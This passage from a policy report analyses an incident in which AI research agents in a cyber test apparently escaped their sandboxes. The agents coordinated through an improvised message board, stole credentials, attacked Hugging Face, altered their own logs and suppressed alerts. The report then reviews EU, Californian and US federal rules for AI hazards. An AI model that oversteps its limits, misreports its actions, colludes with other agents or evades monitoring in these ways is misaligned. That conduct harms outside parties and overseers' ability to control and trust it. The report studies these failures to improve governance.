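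The two main accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report stresses that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents on the board had quickly found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, but their recorded reasoning shows that they assumed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

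METR's explanation seems better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly agrees, noting that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped the agents, because they were looking for clues about the scorer.

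Agents also changed one another's behaviour. One agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover harming a real outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part. A test of the first agent alone might have ended at the pause and recorded it as good behaviour.

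METR's findings have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR caught several errors in this analysis and expects that it missed others.

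In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered the record to show something other than what they did. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, so they probably don't affect the main figures. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Either way, tests are less reliable if a model can alter the evidence of how it behaved.

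### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that this was going on |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
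| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigated |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the platform with a public model from a leading US developer, but the model's cyber safeguards hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI's attacking agents ran without such safeguards.

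OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later was about an attack on OpenAI itself, in which agents gained administrator control of a research computing cluster. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, a week after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

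OpenAI says the break-in did not improve the agents' scores, so someone comparing those scores with a capability threshold would have seen nothing unusual. The important result was how the agents behaved during the test, which OpenAI was not monitoring closely enough.

### Which parts of the danger were on the list

OpenAI had listed cyberattack as a risk and was measuring it when the attack happened. Its April 2025 framework also partly covered loss of control, by naming long-term autonomous action and undermining safeguards as research categories, which have no thresholds.

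The framework had no category for coordination among agents that were meant to work separately, or for a safety test that causes the harm it is meant to prevent. Either could turn a listed hazard into a much larger one. Many agents can combine discoveries that would be of little use to one agent alone, and a test of dangerous abilities gives them a reason to attack something.

Here too, some people already knew about the unlisted behaviour. OpenAI staff had seen the message-board behaviour in May, and several researchers told METR that the models tended to improvise such boards. METR adds that other companies' agents have done the same, and links to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

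### What the framework required before internal use

At the High level, the framework requires safeguards only before release. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, so this requirement might never have applied to it. An employee could have followed the release rules and still run the test that led to the attack.

The Critical level does cover development, but OpenAI finds out whether a model has reached it partly by running tests like ExploitGym, which are most informative with the safeguards off. If the safeguards become compulsory only after a worrying result, the first dangerous test takes place without them.

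Biosafety rules handle this better. They require stricter containment for growing a virus than for testing a patient's sample, as they did with the new coronavirus in 2020. Drawing out a model's full hacking ability is closer to growing the virus, so OpenAI should have used its strongest isolation and monitoring for ExploitGym and assumed, even before the model had a score, that it was dangerous.

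### Why a check at release can come too late

Product-safety rules often focus on inspecting products, such as toasters and toys, before they reach the shops. This works because a toaster stays where its maker puts it and does nothing until somebody uses it, so it will probably do little harm in the factory.

Neither condition held for the research model. It was active during development, and the company it harmed had not agreed to take part in the test. A rule that applied only to products on sale would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, but not the model that did most of the damage. The US requirement that companies give notice before producing a new chemical fits this case better than a check before sale, though even that notice could come after a dangerous experiment.

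The argument has limits, because some product rules do cover development, such as those requiring approval before a company tests a new drug on people. Checks at release also protect far more users, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that its public safeguards would have helped. When the company replayed some of the agents' work through the review system it offers customers, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had built these protections for its products but left them off the models it was testing.

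### Abilities that come from outside the model

A developer can make an AI system more capable without retraining the model. The developer can let the model compute for longer on each task, add tools, grant access to restricted data or accounts, or run many more copies. All four sources of extra ability appeared in July.

| Source of extra ability | Its part in the incident |
|---|---|
| More computing at run time | Agents with larger reasoning budgets were likelier to use the message board |
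| Added tools | A service for installing software became a way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| Access to restricted assets | Exposed and stolen credentials let agents into systems that would otherwise have kept them out |
| Wide deployment | Tens of thousands of agents worked at once, and one agent's discovery could help hundreds |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test result can go out of date without any change to the model's weights. Suppose a tester had checked on 10 July whether a Sol agent could read protected data on Hugging Face, and the agent had failed. Early the next day, an agent posted one of Hugging Face's system credentials to the message board. According to OpenAI, a Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The tester's result would have been out of date a day after the test.

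Running more copies makes an escape more likely even if the copies can't communicate. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 finds a way out of its sandbox. A tester who watches 100 independent runs has about a 1% chance of seeing an escape, while a company that starts 20,000 has about an 86% chance of at least one. Isolated agents would learn nothing from another agent's escape, but if they share a message board, all of them may be able to follow.

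The setup a model runs in can also make it safer. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. This is encouraging for customers, but it means that a good result for the public product is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a laboratory.

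A test result therefore holds only under the conditions of the test. Retesting on a fixed schedule, as Microsoft and Naver plan to do, may miss a change made in an afternoon. Developers could instead record the test conditions and test again after any large change to them. This would not catch changes the developer doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, never intended its agents to have a message board.

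### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shut down the research model, locked away the weights and removed ExploitGym from use. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

OpenAI is building stronger isolation for risky experiments, with separate barriers so that a single flaw should no longer open a path to the internet. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which addresses one of the main causes. Audits for unwanted behaviour will now include models that OpenAI uses only internally.

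Its most relevant new rule requires a separate system to examine the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers other tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the rule depends on what the model can do and applies before release, it closes much of the gap left by the framework's High level.

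OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and detecting a known attack is much easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

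OpenAI says it is now defining who may halt a test run and who must approve restarting it, a change that may matter just as much. In June, its staff saw the agents' activity, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Better detection would have added little if nobody had clear authority, or a clear duty, to act on it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state is relying on unfair competition and public nuisance law, two broad areas that don't require it to show that a particular AI hazard was on a list.

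*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May, June and early July support his claim, at least for the risk that agents would get out of their sandboxes again. Even the choice of target had a precedent, since OpenAI's investigation found that on 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform.

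The scale of the attack was harder to predict. One of the outside investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. But OpenAI's staff had received alerts that an outside expert in July did not have, and they did not need to predict an attack by 700 agents to see that the test should stop.

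OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. OpenAI has been unusually open about the technical details, and it deserves credit for inviting METR in. But Pusateri's claim that every major lab has identified the problem makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

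The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The court orders would probably matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

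Xinhua reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public knew of at most a third of these incidents.

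## Laws and bills that define AI hazards in advance

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws that are much older than frontier AI. Laws written specifically for AI usually specify in advance the dangers they cover. The EU uses long lists of uses and a procedure for amending them, while California and the main bill in the House of Representatives use a short definition of catastrophe. When a hazard appears that the text does not cover, the response depends largely on whether any official can act before legislators change the text.

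### The AI Act's banned and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since August 2024, regulates most AI systems according to their use. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, including exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

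A separate list, Annex III, covers high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the justice system and elections. It includes software that ranks job applicants. Companies that make high-risk systems must assess their risks, test them, keep records and make human oversight possible. Another part of the Act puts similar duties on companies that make AI safety components for products such as lifts and medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

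The Act has few requirements for a use on neither list beyond some transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes. The US rule for genetic research, by contrast, bars a laboratory from assuming that an unlisted microbe belongs in the safest group.

The European Commission must review both lists every year, but it can change only one of them by itself.

| Change | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
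| Add a high-risk use within the eight areas | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time | The risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
| Add a new high-risk area | Parliament and the Council | They must amend the Act |
| Ban a practice | Parliament and the Council | They must amend the Act |

If a new kind of hiring software turned out to be harmful, the Commission could add it fairly quickly, because employment is already one of the eight areas. It could not do the same for a companion chatbot that worsens some users' delusions, because none of the areas covers companionship. The Act's ban on manipulation might apply, but it refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the company may not have intended any manipulation.

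The company could therefore probably keep selling the chatbot under the AI Act on the day the problem was discovered. Other EU laws might prevent this. The general product safety regulation requires consumer products to be safe even when no specific rule covers the danger, and the AI Act's preamble calls it a "safety net". It is less clear how well that regulation covers harm from conversation. The AI Act itself lets national authorities order a company to fix a system already classed as high-risk if it presents a risk, even if the system complies with all the rules.

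### How nudification apps reached the list

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. An app called DeepNude drew worldwide attention in June 2019, and its creator withdrew it within days. By the following year, a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had produced images of more than 100,000 women. So the hazard was well known when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but neither the proposal nor the Act as adopted in 2024 banned such apps. The Act required people who published deepfakes to label them, but labels do little to help the victims of fake nudes.

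A much larger episode changed the politics. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. X restricted the feature in mid-January 2026.

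| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, with no ban on nudification |
| Late December 2025 | Grok begins producing sexualised images on a large scale |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens an investigation of X and Grok under the EU's law on online platforms |
| March 2026 | The Council and Parliament each support adding a ban to the Omnibus |
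| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Under the deal that legislators reached in May, it applies both to apps designed to make either kind of image and to systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making them. The safeguards provision is important because a ban on specialised apps alone would not have covered Grok, which is a general chatbot.

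The change took a little over eleven months from the start of the Grok episode, which is fast for EU legislation. The original Act took more than three years. The timing was also lucky, because a bill to amend the Act was already under discussion. Counting from DeepNude, it took almost seven and a half years to update the list.

Legislators knew enough to include nudification in the list of bans from the beginning, but they did so only after a scandal. In the meantime, the Commission could use the platform law against X because X is a very large platform, but it could not have used those powers against a small app downloaded from a website. The new ban also covers only sexual images. If people started using image generators to make fake pictures of classmates being tortured, legislators would have to decide again whether to amend the list.

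### The Code of Practice and its duty to look further

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do too many things to be regulated by a list of uses. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as any risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

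The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
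- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other hazards. For example, they might examine whether a model could worsen delusions in vulnerable users during long conversations.

The developer first lists the risks the model could pose to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, so this one should be on the list. The developer has to consider research, earlier incidents and near misses, what it has learned from similar models, and any warnings from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.

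Next it examines the nature and source of each risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU and be able to spread at scale. The Code also names features that make a risk more likely to qualify, such as harm that develops quickly or is hard to reverse. It does not require these features, so a slow harm can still qualify. Slow harms are much less likely to meet OpenAI's criteria for its tracked categories.

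If the developer concludes that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, gather evidence, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. It then sets a standard for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, that standard must include measurable tiers, such as capability levels. For other risks, the developer can use another kind of criterion if tiers don't fit, so it can't leave a risk out just because there is no good benchmark. It describes its reasoning and safeguards in a report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market.

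This is a much better starting point than a closed list. The Code included collusion between AI systems among the possible sources of risk a year before OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the Code, but its own framework still had no category for coordination between agents.

The Grok episode is another reason for caution. The Code's examples include risks from intimate images made without consent, and xAI had signed the relevant chapter months before the episode. Its image generator may not have been large enough for the duty to apply. But even where the duty applies, the developer searches for risks and decides first whether they are systemic. A company that doesn't want to find an expensive new risk can search half-heartedly, and it would be up to the AI Office to notice.

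If an unlisted hazard appeared after release, a signatory would have to reconsider its risk assessment without waiting for anyone to amend the Code. If the hazard had already caused serious harm, the signatory would also have to report it, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The AI Office could demand information and test the model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and as a last resort it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are strong, but the model would stay on sale while officials and the developer worked out what was wrong.

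### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before release, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million.

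Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

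The definition requires a single incident, so it leaves out harm that accumulates over many. If criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but each fraud would be far below it. The definition would also exclude the harm from a chatbot that worsens delusions, both because that harm accumulates over many incidents and because none of the three routes describes it.

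The routes also have less obvious gaps. If a skilled hacker used a model to plan and run a devastating cyberattack, the attack would not clearly fit any of them, because the weapons clause omits cyber weapons and the cyberattack clause requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview over this kind of misuse. The definition could also exclude an accident in which a model helped well-meaning scientists create an organism that escaped and killed thousands, because the organism would not be a weapon.

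The law does not define "foreseeable", but courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the same position should have anticipated. They do not require anyone to have predicted the exact details. A company therefore can't escape its duties just by failing to think about a danger that experts had described. Most of the hazards in CSB's study of chemical accidents were already documented, and if AI hazards are similar, most would be foreseeable in this sense. Hazards that nobody could reasonably have anticipated fall outside the law until a first accident makes a second one foreseeable.

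If a hazard that SB 53 does not list appeared in California, the company would probably not have to do anything about it under that law, not even mention it in its framework or report it to the state. An employee who spotted the hazard might not get the law's whistleblower protection either, because the part that protects warnings about public danger also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The state would have to use other laws, as it did against OpenAI. SB 53 requires officials to review every year which models and companies it should cover, but it does not require a similar review of the three routes to catastrophic risk.

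### How California is putting the law into practice

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management instead of setting safety standards for models. It makes them disclose what they are doing and gives public bodies some power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. Legislators are meant to use the resulting evidence to write better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

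On this view, the narrow definition matters less because it is meant to be temporary. But companies must send the state evidence mostly about hazards already in the definition, so the law is not a good way to learn about the missing ones. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured. The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under a different clause, about models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

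The Carnegie report says California still has to settle basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state needs to get enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity for testing and assessment, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The criticism is sympathetic, and since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state emergency office and another Anthropic, which the law regulates.

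California already seems to be moving beyond disclosure. Eight days after the Carnegie report came out, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 with much the same definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps SB 53's figures, its requirement of a single incident and the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", but changes some details.

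| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that isn't publicly available, with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Harmful conduct without oversight | A cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | The same |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
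| Property losses | Tangible or intangible property | The same, but not a fall in the value of shares |

Adding cyber weapons extends the definition to cover a hacker who uses a model as an assistant, and the wider rule on loss of control would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Excluding share values narrows the definition, so an AI-driven attack on a stock exchange that wiped out $50 billion in share value but did little other damage would not count as a catastrophe.

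The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for company frameworks and review them at least once a year. Those frameworks would have to explain how a developer decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. For "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, independent organisations licensed by the government would judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

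The bill is unusual in defining "good enough". A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. But the comparison is lopsided because it counts all of a model's expected benefits but only the risks that meet the definition. An unlisted hazard would carry no weight, however serious. A model could pass this test because it was expected to save companies billions of dollars, even if it was expected to make a very large number of people ill over several years.

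The licensing rules deal better with change. An organisation that applies for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with new developments in AI, and the government must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. This should help assessors find new ways a model could cause a listed harm, but it gives them no authority over unlisted harms. The bill's section on rulemaking does not let the Under Secretary add to the routes listed in the definition either. The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue or spending that bring a company under the law, so these changes could reduce the number of companies covered but not increase it.

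If an unlisted hazard appeared, Congress would therefore probably have to amend the law. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power added. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending, so an emergency power based on that term would have the same gaps.

Other proposals in Washington may be more flexible. A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty resembles the general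 duty clause in US workplace safety law. It could apply to a new hazard immediately, unless Congress limited it to a fixed list of catastrophes. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law again starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. These two figures now appear so often that every frontier AI law in the country could fail to cover a harm that falls just below them or doesn't occur all at once.

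### A proposal for federal hazard levels

None of these American measures has a numbered scale like the one Anthropic borrowed from biosafety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would create one for the whole industry. The document names neither a sponsor nor a bill, so it is best read as a political outline, not legislation.

It has three parts. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would have six months to publish it and would test it against real incidents. Second, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full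 access to their facilities and models. Third, AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would go through risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

The proposal cites biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities as models for its scale. The nuclear categories, the simpler of the two, depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the effects of an accident could reach. Category 3 means an accident could have serious consequences only close to the material, Category 2 elsewhere on the site, and Category 1 beyond the site. Officials can measure how much plutonium a building holds, but an AI model has no comparable quantity, and the amount of computing used in training is a poor substitute.

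It is also fairly easy to write rules for radioactive substances that aren't listed by name. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a table of how much of each radioactive substance a company can hold before it must consider an emergency plan. The table names particular substances, but it also has a row for "any other alpha emitter" and another for other substances that emit beta or gamma radiation. This works because all alpha emitters do harm in a broadly similar way. Nobody could write a sensible row for "any other dangerous ability" of an AI model and attach one set of safeguards to it.

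Biosafety levels are a better comparison, but the proposal uses only the principle that riskier models should have stronger protections. In a laboratory, the level also depends on the procedure. An AI scale that assigned one level to each model would not account for this. For example, the research model that attacked Hugging Face probably needed much stronger protection in that test than in ordinary use.

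The examiners could be more useful than the scale. An examiner at OpenAI in the early summer of 2026 might have seen agents leaving messages for one another and asked why the test was continuing, even without a hazard level that covered message boards. US bank regulators already place permanent teams of examiners in the largest banks, partly to notice problems that don't appear in the standard reports. But the proposal restricts AI examiners to national security and expressly keeps them out of business decisions and content moderation. They might have had a say about the agents, but probably not about a sycophantic chatbot.

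The outline does not explain what an examiner could do about a danger outside the scale. Without the power to stop work, the examiner would have to either persuade the company to stop or report the problem and wait for the agencies to revise the levels.

### Senator Cantwell's principles and Microsoft's case for compulsory tests

Two other proposals from late 2026 would also have the government, not the companies, decide what is safe enough. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

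| | Hazard-level proposal | Cantwell | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers it names | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | The same, plus self-improving AI and agents that escape from tests | Mainly autonomous AI research, misuse and loss of control |
| Who would check | Federal examiners inside companies | Government and independent experts | Developers, outside assessors and, for the most advanced models, the government |
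| When | While the company builds the model | Continuously, with an independent audit before release | Before release for the government's tests |
| How it would deal with new dangers | No stated procedure | Regular updates to the standards | Powers that legislators grant in advance |

Cantwell's list reflects recent events. It includes "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments" because agents had just done that, and the item would have seemed odd a year earlier. Building a list this way is reasonable but reactive, as was the EU's ban on nudification apps. She says the standards must address catastrophic risks "including" the ones she names, so NIST could add another without waiting for Congress.

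It could not do so immediately. Binding federal rules normally require a public process in which an agency proposes a change, invites comments and gives reasons for its decision. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns against assuming that an agency can rewrite binding requirements whenever it likes. This slow process makes it harder for companies to influence the rules in private, but a new hazard could exist for months before the standards included it. Until then, a model that met every standard in force could pass Cantwell's audit.

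Microsoft goes furthest in planning for unknown hazards. It says legislation should "establish authority in advance" to deal with other capabilities that become too consequential to leave to private companies. The government could begin by asking for more information or tests, then impose safeguards, monitoring and conditions on release. If those were not enough, it could restrict access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. Such a law would let officials respond as soon as they learned of a new hazard, and respond mildly if the evidence was weak.

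That is an advantage over a fixed definition, but it gives officials a great deal of discretion. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed what can happen when the government acts without a published standard. Microsoft's graduated steps would probably have led to a calmer result, though a law would still need to specify how much evidence each step requires and how a company can appeal. Microsoft also builds AI models and sells computing power to other developers, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, though to its credit the plan could restrict its own business.

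Many outside groups want something similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The existing federal arrangement is much weaker. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it, and that companies take part voluntarily.

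### Whether the government can require tests that don't exist yet

A serious practical objection to all of these plans is that they would require measuring things nobody yet knows how to measure. Khan made this case in June 2026 in a line-by-line review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which proposed mandatory government evaluations before release. Loss of control and self-improving AI have no accepted measurements, and experts have not agreed on methods even for cyberattacks and weapons. There is also no established profession of certified assessors. Khan argues that single sentences in the blueprint describe work that would take several years.

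Definitions are a problem too. OpenAI's blueprint applied its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Khan points to a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of a reportable incident still hadn't been settled, even though cyber incidents are much more familiar than an AI model evading control.

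The blueprint also gave the evaluators little power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would run the tests, could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If a tester found an unlisted hazard a week before the deadline, the center could tell the company and the public but could not delay the release to investigate.

Supporters have a partial reply. Microsoft says governments "need not build this capacity from scratch", because companies and outside testers have already developed standards and practices that officials can use while keeping the final say. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for adopting the safeguards people already agree on, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as AI improves. It warns against letting the pursuit of perfect rules block good ones. Neither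 document answers Khan's objections one by one.

The reply is fairly convincing for hacking and biological weapons, where testers have years of experience and can at least tell a weak model from a very dangerous one. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the industry doesn't have good methods for the government to borrow. Borrowing its methods could also lead the government to miss the same problems the companies miss.

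The objection also applies more to laws that forbid the release of any model above a certain score, which need a reliable score, than to laws that make companies report incidents, open their records or admit examiners. Disclosure and inspection are also the measures most likely to reveal a hazard that nobody has listed. Khan thinks the government could put transparency in place sooner than the rest of OpenAI's blueprint, since published frameworks and state laws already provide templates. Congress could start with transparency and add pass marks for particular dangers once the tests are good enough.

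The order matters because federal law may replace state law. OpenAI's blueprint would have overridden state rules on the same risks, and the FRONTIER Act would override them for three functions. Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws at once, while the federal tests take years to build. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the first regulations and at least a year before companies had to publish their frameworks. If the state laws stopped applying on the day the Act passed, people would have less protection during that year, even from the hazards that California now lists.

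## Proposals for catching hazards that no list names

Company frameworks and AI laws mostly address dangers that somebody has already described. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that this makes AI companies look much more in control than they are. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the three write for themselves, not the institute. They compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield and judge frameworks by three tests.

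| What a framework should do | In a minefield | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the threats people understand | Avoid the mines you can detect | Most frameworks try, with serious gaps |
| Improve people's understanding of the risks | Get better at detecting mines | Some effort, including published research by Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Account for threats nobody yet understands | Avoid the mines you can't detect | Largely absent |

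The review covered OpenAI's framework from 2023 and four others from early 2025. At least three of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but the complaint still mostly holds. When SaferAI graded twelve frameworks, no company scored above 10% for having a process to identify unknown risks.

Collman and his co-authors contrast this with the petroleum industry, which often separates "Known" from "Unknown" risks. A risk is Known once the company has documented it and managers have formally accepted it or adopted a plan to reduce it. It is Unknown if the organisation did not expect it, even if somebody there did. After an accident or near miss, investigators try to turn Unknown risks into Known ones. By this definition, the message boards that OpenAI's agents built were an Unknown risk in May 2026, although a team at the company had seen one. A petroleum-style investigation would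 have made somebody write the problem down and take responsibility for it.

The comparison is less helpful for dangers that nobody has noticed. Investigators need an accident or a near miss to study, so their work helps people detect a hazard only after it has caused one.

### The case for concentrating on named hazards

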